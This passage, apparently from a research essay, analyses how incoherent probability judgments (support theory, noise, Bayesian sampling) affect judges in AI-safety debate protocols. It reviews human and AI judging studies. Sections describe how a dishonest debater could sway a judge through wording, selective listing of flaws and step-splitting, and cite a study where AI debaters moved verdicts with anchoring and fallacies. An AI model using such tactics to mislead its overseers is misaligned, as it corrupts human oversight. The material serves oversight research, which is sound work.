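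Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found a similar pattern in AI models and point out that always answering 0.5 would also produce it (*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*). People rarely do that, but the pattern alone can't show that they have coherent underlying beliefs.

If the excess really is d, then d was about 0.25 for the students, the value in the bottom row of the five-step table. But they were guessing about the weather from memory, and a judge with an inspection report may be much less noisy.

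### Noise and the conjunction fallacy

Noise can also make people rate a joint claim as more likely than one of its parts. If A has a probability of 0.20 and "A and B" has 0.18, random scatter will often reverse their order. Costello and Watts estimated each student's d from the last six combinations in the table, and students with a higher d committed the fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation is partly a result of how the two were measured, because anyone who overestimates joint events will score higher on both. It still counts against the averaging model of Nilsson and colleagues, in which more scatter should make the fallacy rarer.

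In this simple version of the model, at most half of people's answers can break the conjunction rule, but 85% did in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts reply that confusing wording inflated such results, and that better-controlled studies find rates between 10% and 50%. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains that Costello and Watts later allowed for extra noise in "and" and "or" judgments, since these require people to keep track of more than one event. If d is 0.10 for A and 0.15 for "A and B", underlying probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04 become average judgments of 0.14 and 0.18, so the fallacy appears even in averages.

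With extra noise, the combination that should cancel no longer cancels exactly. If the extra noise is 0.05 and the probabilities of A and B add up to 0.6, the combination averages −0.04, which is about what the second experiment found. Allowing for extra noise makes the model more realistic but also harder to refute.

The decomposition gap also depends on whether d is the same for the whole argument as for its steps. If the judge of the five-step argument has a d of 0.05 for each step but 0.10 for the whole argument, the direct verdict falls from 0.86 to 0.82 and the gap from 0.16 to 0.12. The gap closes if the d for the whole argument reaches about 0.25.

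### A sensible correction with the same effect

Zhu and colleagues arrive at the same formula without assuming that people misread anything. In their Bayesian Sampler, people remember or imagine a small number of cases, N, and then correct for having so few. Someone who pictures a single throw at a coconut shy, and sees it hit, shouldn't conclude that every throw will hit. So people act as if they had also seen β extra hits and β extra misses. If S of the N imagined throws hit, the judgment is

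(S + β) / (N + 2β).

With one hit in one throw and β at 1, this gives 2/3 instead of 1. On average, the judgment follows the noise formula with

d = β / (N + 2β).

For example, 18 imagined cases with β at 1 give a d of 0.05, and two cases give 0.25. The pull towards 0.5 is worthwhile because it makes a judge with few samples more accurate overall, although it also makes the judge less coherent.

The two models differ on conditional probabilities. In the noise model, someone judging how often it is icy when it is frosty may misread both the ice and the frost. In the Bayesian Sampler, the person imagines only frosty days and makes the usual correction. To tell the models apart, Zhu and colleagues used combinations such as

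P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) − P(A).

This quantity is zero for a coherent judge and averages zero in the noise model. In the Bayesian Sampler, it should be positive for two closely related events if both are rare and negative if both are common.

Fifty-nine students judged rare weather in England ("icy" and "frosty") and common weather ("normal" and "typical"). Seven of the eight average combinations differed reliably from zero, all in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts. The Bayesian Sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, against 18 for the noise model. In another experiment, with 84 students and more loosely related events, the combinations were close to zero, as both models predict.

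The evidence is more mixed on the spread of each person's answers. The Bayesian Sampler fits better if people imagine only a few cases, but the noise model fits as well or better if they imagine many. Zhu and colleagues add that a noise model in which people recall only the frosty days would exactly match the averages of their own model, the Bayesian Sampler.

For the five-step argument, the choice between the models hardly matters. The Bayesian Sampler gives the same figures even if the steps are related. The noise model gives nearly the same figures, because the judge is almost sure of the earlier steps and will rarely mistake a false step for a true one. The models would differ more for an argument with doubtful, closely connected steps.

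### Effects of wording that noise doesn't explain

In both models, the average judgment depends on how probable an event is, not on how the question describes it, so neither can explain why people thought eight-year-old Sarah was less likely to hate some types of pets when the question named horses. Zhu and colleagues accept that noise explains why separately judged parts add up to too much, but not why listing an atypical part within one question lowers the answer.

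Their later model, in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, addresses this by dropping the assumption that people draw each case independently, so each imagined case tends to resemble the one before. Someone who starts with tarantulas will go on to other animals that a child might hate, while someone who starts with horses will keep thinking of animals that a child probably likes for a while. If people draw only a few samples, the starting point affects their answer.

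This account fits the direction of the results, but the paper doesn't simulate them, because that would require further assumptions about which cases lie near each other. The account also has to explain why memorising the word "horses" beforehand made no difference. Presumably only the question itself sets the starting point.

In the later model, answers are pulled towards 1/M instead of 0.5, where M is the number of possibilities the question encourages people to consider. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week lean towards 1/2, while people asked which day will be the hottest, and how likely it is to be Sunday, lean towards 1/7.

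Symmetric noise also requires complementary judgments to add up to 1, but they don't always. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* calculates an average total of 0.916 from an earlier study by Villejoubert and Mandel. Like the question about the freezing points of alcohol and gasoline, this suggests that judgments are pulled more in one direction than the other.

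Critics of the noise model also point to reversals of order. People may think that B is less likely than C if A is true, yet rate "A and B" as more likely than "A and C". Noise that pulls every judgment in the same way can't cause this reversal. Costello and Watts replied that their model can produce it with suitable settings, because it treats conditional judgments differently. The basic Bayesian Sampler can't, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

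### What averaging over judges can fix

Averaging over many judges removes the scatter in their answers but not the pull towards 0.5. If each judge in the five-step example draws on 100 remembered cases, a typical answer about a step is about 0.02 away from the average of 0.93, and the mean of 100 judges' answers is typically only 0.002 away. But that mean is still centred on 0.93, although the judges' underlying belief is 0.98, and the gap remains 0.16.

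Averaging can even expose more incoherence. Nilsson and colleagues asked people the same questions twice and found more conjunction fallacies in the averages than in the single answers. Costello and Watts think rounding caused this. The answers came in steps of ten points, so "A" and "A and B" often tied. Ties don't count as fallacies, but averaging broke some of them. In their simulation of the experiment, averaging raised the fallacy rate from 16% to 19%.

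This matters for Buhl and colleagues' safety case, which relies on random errors averaging out. A judge's misreadings are random, but they systematically pull the average probability toward 0.5. The pull does little harm when the judge only has to say yes or no to a single leaf, because it never moves the average judgment across 0.5. It can change the result when a protocol multiplies the answers. With twenty steps at 0.98 and a d of 0.05, the judges' underlying probability for the whole argument is 0.67 and their average direct verdict is 0.65, but the recomposed verdict is 0.24. A large panel of such judges would accept every step and, if asked directly, the whole argument, but a protocol that multiplied their answers would reject it.

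## What do these findings predict for a debate judge?

An argument joins its steps with "and", while support theory and most of the research on unpacking concern "or". But denying that all the steps are correct produces an "or" claim. "This five-step argument contains a flaw" is true if step 1 is wrong, or step 2 is wrong, or any of the others is. The first-flaw partition divides this claim into the mutually exclusive parts that support theory requires.

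Engineers draw the same structure as a fault tree, a diagram that sorts a system's possible faults into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how the layout of a tree for "a car fails to start" affects people's judgments. People hardly noticed what the researchers had left out of the tree. They judged a branch more important when it was split into two, but adding detail otherwise made little difference. One fault is enough to make an argument unsound, much as one fault is enough to stop a car from starting.

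The participants in all this research were judging cars, crimes and students' majors, not debates. To apply the results to a debate judge, we have to assume that someone who has read arguments about a claim responds to its wording in the same way as someone who has read a sentence or two. Any claim about judges based on these results is therefore a prediction that depends on this assumption.

### A flaw that gets 0.20 whole and 0.40 in parts

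Suppose a judge reads the bridge argument and gives "there is a flaw" a probability of 0.20. The judge then considers the five first-flaw claims one at a time and gives each 0.08, for a total of 0.40. If the judge's answers to a claim and its denial add up to 1, the direct verdict on the argument claim is 0.80 and the recomposed verdict is 0.60, so the decomposition gap is +0.20.

Support theory can explain these answers. Suppose "no flaw" has a support of 12 and each of the five first-flaw claims has a support of 1 when the judge considers it by itself. If the five claims have a support of only 3 when packed into "a flaw", the direct answer is 3/(3 + 12) = 0.20. When the question is about step 2, the alternative is "no flaw, or a first flaw in some other step". The parts of that alternative have a total support of 16, but suppose they have only 11.5 when packed together. The answer is then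 1/(1 + 11.5) = 0.08, and five such answers add up to 0.40. If packing did not reduce support, both routes would put the probability of a flaw at 5/17, or 0.29. By that standard, the direct answer is too low and the recomposed answer is too high.

Noise can produce the same answers. Suppose a judge misreads each remembered case with a probability of 0.05 and has an underlying probability of a flaw of 0.167. The direct answer averages 0.9 × 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.20. Each first-flaw claim has an underlying probability of 0.033, and its answer averages 0.9 × 0.033 + 0.05 = 0.08. On this account, the direct verdict is close to what the judge believes and the recomposed verdict is far off. Someone who saw only the six answers couldn't tell whether the judge's undistorted view was 0.17 or 0.29.

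Averaging fits less well. The first-flaw answers imply a probability of 0.92 for step 1, falling to 0.88 for step 5 given the earlier steps. A judge who averaged these numbers would give the whole argument about 0.90, not 0.80.

Conditional questions, which ask about each step given the earlier ones, could help to separate support theory from noise. Coherent answers would give the same result as the first-flaw claims, but each question compares one step being right with that same step being wrong, so the alternative doesn't include flaws in other steps. If no support is lost to packing, the judge in the support-theory example gives answers that multiply to 12/17, or 0.71, and the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.09. Noise still pulls every answer towards 0.5, so the noisy judge's answers multiply to about 0.65 and the gap falls only to 0.15.

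The figure of 0.71 depends on how the judge understands "step 2 is wrong", which is itself a packed claim, since the inspector may have missed a hole, measured the wrong girder or copied an old figure. If the judge discounts the possible mistakes in each step as heavily as those in the whole argument, the answers multiply to 0.81 and the gap nearly disappears. With conditional questions, support theory therefore predicts a gap only if thinking about one step reminds the judge of mistakes they overlook when considering the whole argument.

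### Where the explanations disagree

The table shows the direction each explanation predicts. "Averaging" covers two related ideas, that people average the probabilities of an argument's steps and that they average the support for the items on a list. "Verdict" means the direct verdict on the claim that the argument's defender wants the judge to accept.

| Change | Support theory | Averaging | Noise |
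|---|---|---|---|
| Ask separate questions about the steps, using the first-flaw partition | Positive gap | Positive gap | Positive gap |
| List ways the claim could be true, in one question | Verdict rises or stays the same | Verdict falls if the listed ways are weak | No change |
| List ways the claim could fail, in one question | Verdict falls or stays the same | Verdict rises if the listed failures are unlikely | No change |
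| List only atypical failures | Verdict falls or stays the same | Verdict rises | No change |
| Put one weak step among strong ones | Positive gap of uncertain size | Large positive gap, with the verdict above the weak step | Small positive gap |
| Add more steps | Gap grows if the judge overlooks more flaws | Gap grows while the verdict hardly changes | Gap grows, then shrinks |

All three explanations predict that the judge will trust the whole argument more than its parts justify. A positive gap would therefore do little to show which explanation is right, but it would still matter to anyone choosing a debate protocol.

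Lists within a single question are more revealing. The argument claim can be true in only one way, so a list can include only ways it could fail. The crane claim can be true in several ways. All five steps may be correct, or the bridge may hold despite a mistake because the steel is stronger than assumed in the design tables. Support theory predicts that mentioning ways the claim could be true will help the defender, and that mentioning ways it could fail will help the opponent. If inconsistent answers are only noise, neither should have an effect.

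Laboratory results on atypical lists go against both. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that only atypical examples lowered the judgment, as in the question about Sarah and the pets. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". If judges respond in the same way, asking "Is there a flaw, such as a misprint in the crane's manual, or any other flaw?" should make them trust the argument more than asking "Is there a flaw?" does.

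An argument with one weak step should help distinguish a judge that averages from one that is only noisy. Suppose the judge's underlying probability is 0.50 for step 2 and 0.95 for each of the other four steps, and the steps are independent. The whole argument then has a probability of 0.41. Averaging gives 0.86, which is higher than the probability of step 2, even though a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts. A noisy judge with d = 0.05 gives the argument 0.42 when asked about it directly, and its answers for the five steps multiply to 0.34, a gap of only 0.08.

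Support theory makes no firm prediction for a debate judge, because it leaves open whether an obvious flaw keeps more of its support than an obscure one when packed into a broader claim. Brenner and Koehler tested whether possibilities with strong support lose more of it inside a packed alternative than possibilities with weak support. The strong possibilities lost more in 87% of comparisons in their first experiment, but in an average of only 60% across six sets of judgments.

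Varying the argument's length is another test. If an argument has fifty steps, each with probability 0.98 given the earlier ones, the whole argument has probability 0.36. A judge who averages still gives it 0.98. A noisy judge with d at 0.05 gives it 0.38, but that judge's conditional answers multiply to a recomposed verdict of 0.03. The gap of 0.35 is smaller than the gap of 0.41 at twenty steps because the recomposed verdict is already close to zero and can't fall much further. The first-flaw questions produce an impossible result at a shorter length. With twenty such steps, the same judge's answers to them would add up to 1.30, so the recomposed probability of a sound argument would be −0.30.

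### When listing flaws helps the defender

An opponent who lists possible flaws may do better to leave out the numbers. In an experiment by Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, 376 people read that everyone has a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. They rated how likely the infection was on a slider that ran from 0 to 100 but showed no numbers:

| What people read besides the 58% | Mean rating |
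|---|---|
| One kind of flea causes all the infections | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds of flea can cause the infection | 61.1 |
| Seven kinds of flea can cause it, with a percentage for each | 47.9 |

Naming the causes raised the rating, as support theory predicts. Also giving the percentage for each cause, such as 8% for one kind of flea, more than reversed the effect, even though the percentages summed to the 58% that everyone had seen. Karmarkar and Kupor think that small numbers prompt people to think of reasons why the outcome won't happen, and that people combine these thoughts more like averaging than adding.

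In another experiment, adding a very unlikely second cause lowered people's ratings of how likely an outcome was, even though it made the outcome slightly more likely. One group read that a medicine gives 70% of people a headache by acting on a protein. A second group read that it gives 70% of people a headache through one protein and a further 0.001% through another. The second group rated a headache less likely, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5 in the first group.

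If this carries over to debate, a defender would benefit from volunteering the flaws. A defender who says "There are five places where I could have gone wrong, and the chance is 8% in each" admits to a 40% chance of error but might leave the judge thinking an error is unlikely. Conceding one more flaw with a negligible probability could help even more. This prediction is a stretch because the totals in the flea and headache experiments were higher, at 58% and about 70%, and a flaw with a probability of 20% or 40% already seems unlikely without any list. Participants also used the slider to rate how likely the outcome felt, which may differ from the probability they would state.

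Some debate protocols would show the judge such numbers. In the version of prover-estimator debate where a human checks the estimator's numbers for consistency, the human might accept 0.20 for "a flaw" alongside 0.08 for each first-flaw claim.

A list can also fail because the judge has already heard what is on it. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that unpacking can often make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. They argue that a detailed description is harder to process, and that people take the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. This directly challenges the assumption that connects the laboratory findings to debate, because a judge who has just read ten minutes of argument about rust doesn't need reminding of it. The same list of flaws might therefore raise the judged probability of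 a flaw before the debate and lower it afterwards.

The length of the list may matter too. *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012) reports that consumers thought a failure more likely after imagining reasons for it, but that the effect rose and then fell as they imagined more reasons. So an opponent with three objections might persuade the judge more than an opponent with twelve, though nobody knows where the peak would be for a debate judge.

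### What a debater gains by choosing the description

Suppose the debaters argue about whether the bridge will carry the crane, and the judge gives a direct verdict. "It will hold" has a support of 12, or 15 if the question lists ways it could hold. "It will fail" has a support of 3, or 5 if the question lists ways it could fail. Support theory then gives these probabilities that the bridge will hold:

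| | Failures packed | Failures listed |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of holding packed | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Ways of holding listed | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The judge gives 0.83 when the defender controls the wording and 0.71 when the opponent does, given the same evidence about the bridge. The effect should resemble the one Fox and Birke found in attorneys' settlement advice.

If the bridge is unsafe, the dishonest debater will defend it by describing the sources of its strength one by one and referring to the dangers as "some unforeseen problem". If it's safe, the dishonest debater will argue against it by listing every known cause of bridge collapse.

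A defender can also list the dangers but leave out the one that matters. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) reports that when researchers removed branches from a fault tree, people moved only part of those branches' probability to "all other". So if a defender concedes that "the crane may be overweight, the drawings may be out of date, or something else may be wrong", the judge would probably give rust less weight than if the defender had named it. The fault-tree result for a branch presented in two pieces suggests that an opponent can give "rust in the main girders" more weight by splitting it into "rust in the upstream girder" and "rust in the downstream girder".

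The opponent may gain even more by having the judge consider one flaw before any others. Brenner and Koehler asked 186 students about the chances of the five films nominated for the 1998 Best Picture Oscar. Students who divided 100% among all five gave *Titanic* an average of 56%, while those who judged *Titanic* first and then divided the remainder gave it 77%. The other four films gained 1 to 7 points when judged first. If judges treat flaws the same way, a debate that narrows to one suspected flaw will make that flaw seem likelier, and the effect may be greatest for a flaw that already seemed the most likely. Support theory predicts this boost when the judge must decide whether the first flaw is in step 2, somewhere else, or nowhere, but predicts none when the judge only has to say whether step 2 is right or wrong.

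Even with that simple question, a debater has some room to influence the answer when the judge knows little about the subject. Macchi and colleagues found that the probabilities people give to two complementary claims can add up to less than 1. Such a judge might give 0.4 to "the bearings are sound" and 0.4 to "the bearings are unsound". Each debater would then want the judge to rate the other side's claim.

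When a protocol combines the judge's answers by a rule, that rule determines whether a defender should split an argument or merge its steps. If the protocol multiplies the answers, noise lowers the product with every extra step, so the defender should use a few broad steps. If the protocol accepts an argument when every step gets at least 0.9, the defender should use many narrow steps. An argument with a 0.3 chance of being sound can then pass if it is split into twelve equally probable steps, because 0.3^(1/12) is just over 0.90. A noisy judge with d at 0.05 gives an average answer of 0.9 only when the underlying probability is about 0.944, so the defender would need 22 steps.

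Honest debaters sometimes need the packed question too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who claims that a very large number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor, and finding one may take more computation than either debater has. A judge who considers the number as a whole and sees the test result will reject the dishonest debater's claim. The interval with the smallest factor corresponds to the first flaw. If there are 1,000 intervals, the probability that a particular interval contains the smallest factor averages 0.001, so a judge who looks at only one interval will nearly always side with the dishonest debater.

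### Can the other debater undo it?

The case for debate is that each side has an opponent with a reason to object to one-sided wording. In support theory, the odds that the bridge will hold are the support for "it will hold" divided by the support for "it will fail". If the defender's details multiply the support for "it will hold" by u and the opponent's details multiply the support for "it will fail" by v, the odds change by a factor of u/v. When u and v are equal, they cancel, and the judge gives the same odds as for the packed question.

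When listing possibilities raises support for the two answers by different proportions, the verdict shifts even if both sides list theirs. In the bridge example, listing raises support for holding by a quarter and support for failing by two-thirds, so the verdict with both lists is 0.75 instead of 0.80. Debate should at least remove the extremes of 0.71 and 0.83, since neither side would let the other list its possibilities unanswered. Verdicts should therefore depend less on the wording of the question after a debate than before it.

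A verdict that depends less on wording isn't necessarily more accurate. *Bigger Not Better* (2014) reports four studies in which people predicted their own spending, such as for a week or a holiday. Listing expected expenses always raised their predictions. This removed the error where people had been predicting too little, but made them predict too much where they had been about right. An opponent's list of flaws could likewise correct a judge who trusted an argument too much, but mislead one who had assessed it correctly.

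In the example with the first-flaw claims, an opponent who gets the possible flaws named in the question can raise the probability of a flaw from 0.20 to at most 0.29, the level at which packing no longer hides anything. Asking about the flaws separately raises it to 0.40. An honest opponent who secures separate questions therefore removes the defender's advantage but also pushes the probability 0.11 above 0.29.

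Debate could also make the judge less coherent, because debaters supply evidence as well as wording. Suppose the opponent finds something suspicious about every step, doubling the support for each first-flaw claim from 1 to 2. If packing discounts support by the same proportions as before, the direct probability of a flaw rises from 0.20 to 0.33, while the total of the five separate answers rises from 0.40 to 0.61. The gap on the argument claim grows from 0.20 to 0.28. It would grow further if judges showed the enhancement effect and discounted the alternatives more as the evidence built up. The defender's replies could add to the problem, because an explanation such as the regular repainting makes a step more convincing but also gives it another way to be false.

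How much these effects offset each other depends on what a judge still overlooks after reading both sides. If the judge now has every possible flaw in mind, "a flaw" should get its full support, and the direct answer in the original example should rise to 0.29. The separate answers might still total 0.40, because each one compares a single flaw with a packed alternative. In Koehler and colleagues' study of majors, printing the alternatives in the question removed only about a third of the excess over 1. Support theory therefore suggests that a thorough debate would shrink the gap without closing it. If the gap comes from noise, naming the flaws won't change it, and debate can help only by making the judge's reading of the evidence more reliable.

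## What have studies of human and AI judges found so far?

A short search of preprints found no debate study in which the same judge, or matched groups of judges, evaluated both a claim and its subclaims. One may exist, but for now the size of the decomposition gap in debate is unknown.

Debate experiments usually ask judges for one verdict on the whole question and score it for accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, people judged claims about COVID-19 true or false before and after reading AI systems' arguments, without access to the sources. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that early debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, while later debates between strong human debaters did. Because these scores measure only verdicts on the whole question, they can't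 show whether the same judges would have reached the same answer by judging its parts.

### Human verdicts on whole debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win votes by changing how it argues. The study used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each side described the case, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. The 369 participants, who hadn't read the story, each read one debate and chose which suspect they thought was guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

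The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways. The first used anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. The second added logical fallacies, the third added professional-sounding jargon, and the fourth made the text longer and gave an extra reason. They made two versions of each change for each side and included one unaltered debate per story, for a total of 68 debates.

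Taken together, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67% of the votes when its own side used a manipulation and 50% when the other side did. The 8.6 points are about half of that difference. Estimates for the four individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which of them worked.

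The longer version comes closest to unpacking, because it gave judges another reason to believe the same conclusion. Its estimated effect was the largest, at 11.1 points, but the interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. An effect in this direction would be consistent with both support theory and a simple preference for longer arguments.

Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues first showed every debate to six AI models. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. But training would also favour arguments that move the judge, so the screening may not be very unrealistic.

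Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Speaking order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and some of the difference may come from how hard each mystery was rather than from speaking order. If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was about 52%, when guessing would give 50%. When accuracy is that close to chance, a direct verdict can be a poor standard for judging a recomposed one.

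Of the people who noticed which side was using a manipulation, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. But they named the side after voting, so some may have found bias in the argument they had already rejected. Among the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Narrow questions about the evidence might therefore help judges, but careful readers may also be more likely to mention physical evidence. The experiment didn't test whether narrow questions help, because every participant judged the case as a whole.

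### When checking the parts makes a wrong answer look better

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people narrower questions to check, although their main study wasn't a debate. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

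People with the extra questions were right 73% of the time, and people without them were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who spent hours on research did no better than if they had accepted its answers. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right.

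The extra questions often missed the error. For the twelve problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its questions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. One participant reasoned that a single result that conflicted with the AI's answer could show that the answer was wrong, but found none. This approach makes sense only if the questions cover the places where the answer could be wrong. Suppose an argument has six independent steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being correct. Confirming four of them should raise the probability that the whole argument is correct from 0.53 to 0.81, because the two unchecked steps are as doubtful as before.

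In debate, an opponent has a reason to pick the question that exposes the error. Recchia and colleagues tried a very limited version of debate in an earlier experiment, with one AI-written argument for each answer and no replies. All 192 participants could chat with GPT-3.5 about each question. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69% of the time. The AI model by itself was right 75% of the time.

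### Claims judged whole and step by step

The closest human test of building a verdict on a claim from verdicts on its parts comes from Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to divide difficult reasoning among many people. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations against it.

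Participants never saw the full review. Some judged the claim with no evidence, and some judged it from quotations. Others judged a single step of a longer argument, estimating either how likely a subclaim was given some quotations or how likely the claim was if all its subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
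|---|---|---|---|
| The claim with no evidence | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| Each step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The last two rows roughly correspond to a direct and a recomposed verdict. The two results are too close to separate, and Ought says they don't show whether the methods differ. Ought also chose each row's pass mark after seeing the data, aiming to accept few false claims. For the step-by-step method, the best rule passed a step if nearly everyone who judged it gave it more than 23%. When the median judgment had to exceed 75% instead, accuracy fell to 0.55.

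The weakest-link rule gives a yes or no, so the table contains no decomposition gap. Ought published the individual judgments, so someone could calculate products from them, but different people judged the whole claim and the steps, and they didn't necessarily see the same quotations. The subclaims were also not designed to be equivalent to the claim.

Some errors were in the step from the subclaims to the claim. In one example, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges missed this error even when they saw the subclaims together with the claim.

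AI fact-checkers have a related problem. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four models tended to declare a claim supported or refuted when the evidence conflicted. The researchers then had each model list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict. This corrected 24 of 44 such errors for one model, and 20 of 45, 30 of 72 and 14 of 32 for the others. In one count, the lists removed 17 unjustified verdicts for one side but added 11 unjustified findings of conflict. The lists had made the models more likely to report a conflict without making them better at recognising one. The experiment divided the evidence but not the claim, so it tests only one part of what a debate does.

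How a system combines the parts can matter as much as how well it judges them. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) used a small AI model to score candidate answers. With the same scores, one rule for using them was 6.7 points more accurate than a majority vote, and another was 10 points less accurate. Splitting the evaluation into several scores helped when the system used them to sort the candidates into groups, but not when it added them into one total. The study used only one judge model and two sets of questions.

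### How coherent are AI judges?

If developers train models to stand in for human judges, the models' consistency matters too. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models can tell that a long solution contains an error and how well they can identify the error. On graduate-level science questions, the best model had an F1 score of 0.80 for telling correct solutions from flawed ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model rejects correct solutions or accepts flawed ones. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. These two scores use different scales and can't be compared directly, but GPT-4o did about as well as some other models on the first task and clearly worse than them on the second.

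A judge can therefore be right that an argument has a flaw but wrong about where it is. Some of these mistakes may be differences of opinion. Even when OpenAI's model o3 could read the correct solution next to the flawed one, it agreed with the author about the first error only 79% of the time. A researcher who uses the first-flaw partition needs arguments where people agree on the first flaw.

Testing whether judgments follow the rules of probability measures coherence more directly. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. The larger model in each family was more coherent than the smaller one, but none was fully coherent.

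Those models are now old, but newer ones still differ a lot in coherence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, under which a claim's probability must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models, and the inconsistencies that persisted were unrelated to how long a model reasoned.

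*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found subadditivity in two AI models that chose among three mutually exclusive answers. Qwen3.8-27B gave "A or B" a probability 0.041 lower than the sum of its separate probabilities for A and B. For Jev, a model designed to return decisions with probabilities, the difference was 0.137. Jev's probability for one answer and its probability for "either of the other two" added up to almost exactly 1 on average, so its three separate probabilities must have added up to about 1.14. Support theory predicts this combination, but so does the noise model with d at about 0.14.

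Recent models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy on standard items. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 had violation rates of 0% in English, compared with 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. A good score on such items may not show that a model has learned the rule, because the Linda problem is famous and a model could have learned its answer alone. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev had to choose between an occupation and the same occupation plus membership of an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 trials with the original wording, but wrongly in all 500 with an edited version of the task.

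A model's answers also depend on whether it sees the related questions together. For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote 20 new profiles in the style of Linda's. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends birdwatching, and the joint claim is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The models gave probabilities for the joint claim and its parts either in separate conversations or all at once.

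| Model | How much higher the joint claim came out, relative to its unlikely part, in separate conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.46 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.30 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 3.37 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 3.34 points |

All four differences are below 5 points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. They don't mean that the models committed the fallacy. Even in separate conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the joint claim below its unlikely part on average. But a debate judge who rules on one leaf sees no other answers, as in the separate conversations, where the models were less coherent.

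Asking the models for five weighted estimates instead of one had no confirmed effect on these judgments. In a later experiment on other problems, asking for weights made the answers worse, raising the average error by 2.75 points on problems about updating a probability.

Expressing probabilities in words adds another inconsistency. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentages various expressions stand for. The percentages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 95.7 on average, compared with 85 in earlier research with people. If a judge calls a claim likely and its denial unlikely, a researcher who converts those words into percentages will get a total below 100, and the shortfall may come from the words alone.

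A model trained to imitate people could be less coherent than these general-purpose models. If it predicted people's answers perfectly, it would reproduce their inconsistencies, and making it more coherent would make it a worse imitation.

### Is the direct or the recomposed verdict more accurate?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that breaking up a task is useful as long as people can judge each part correctly more easily than the whole. For a long conjunction, it isn't enough for each part to be slightly easier, because errors in the parts' probabilities accumulate when those probabilities are multiplied.

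Suppose an argument has five steps, each with a true conditional probability of 0.9, and the judge's answer for each step is typically off by 0.02 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, the recomposed verdict is typically off by about 0.03. It is more accurate than the direct verdict only if the judge would be off by more than 0.03 when asked about the whole argument. With twenty steps and the same overall probability of 0.59, the recomposed verdict is off by about 0.05.

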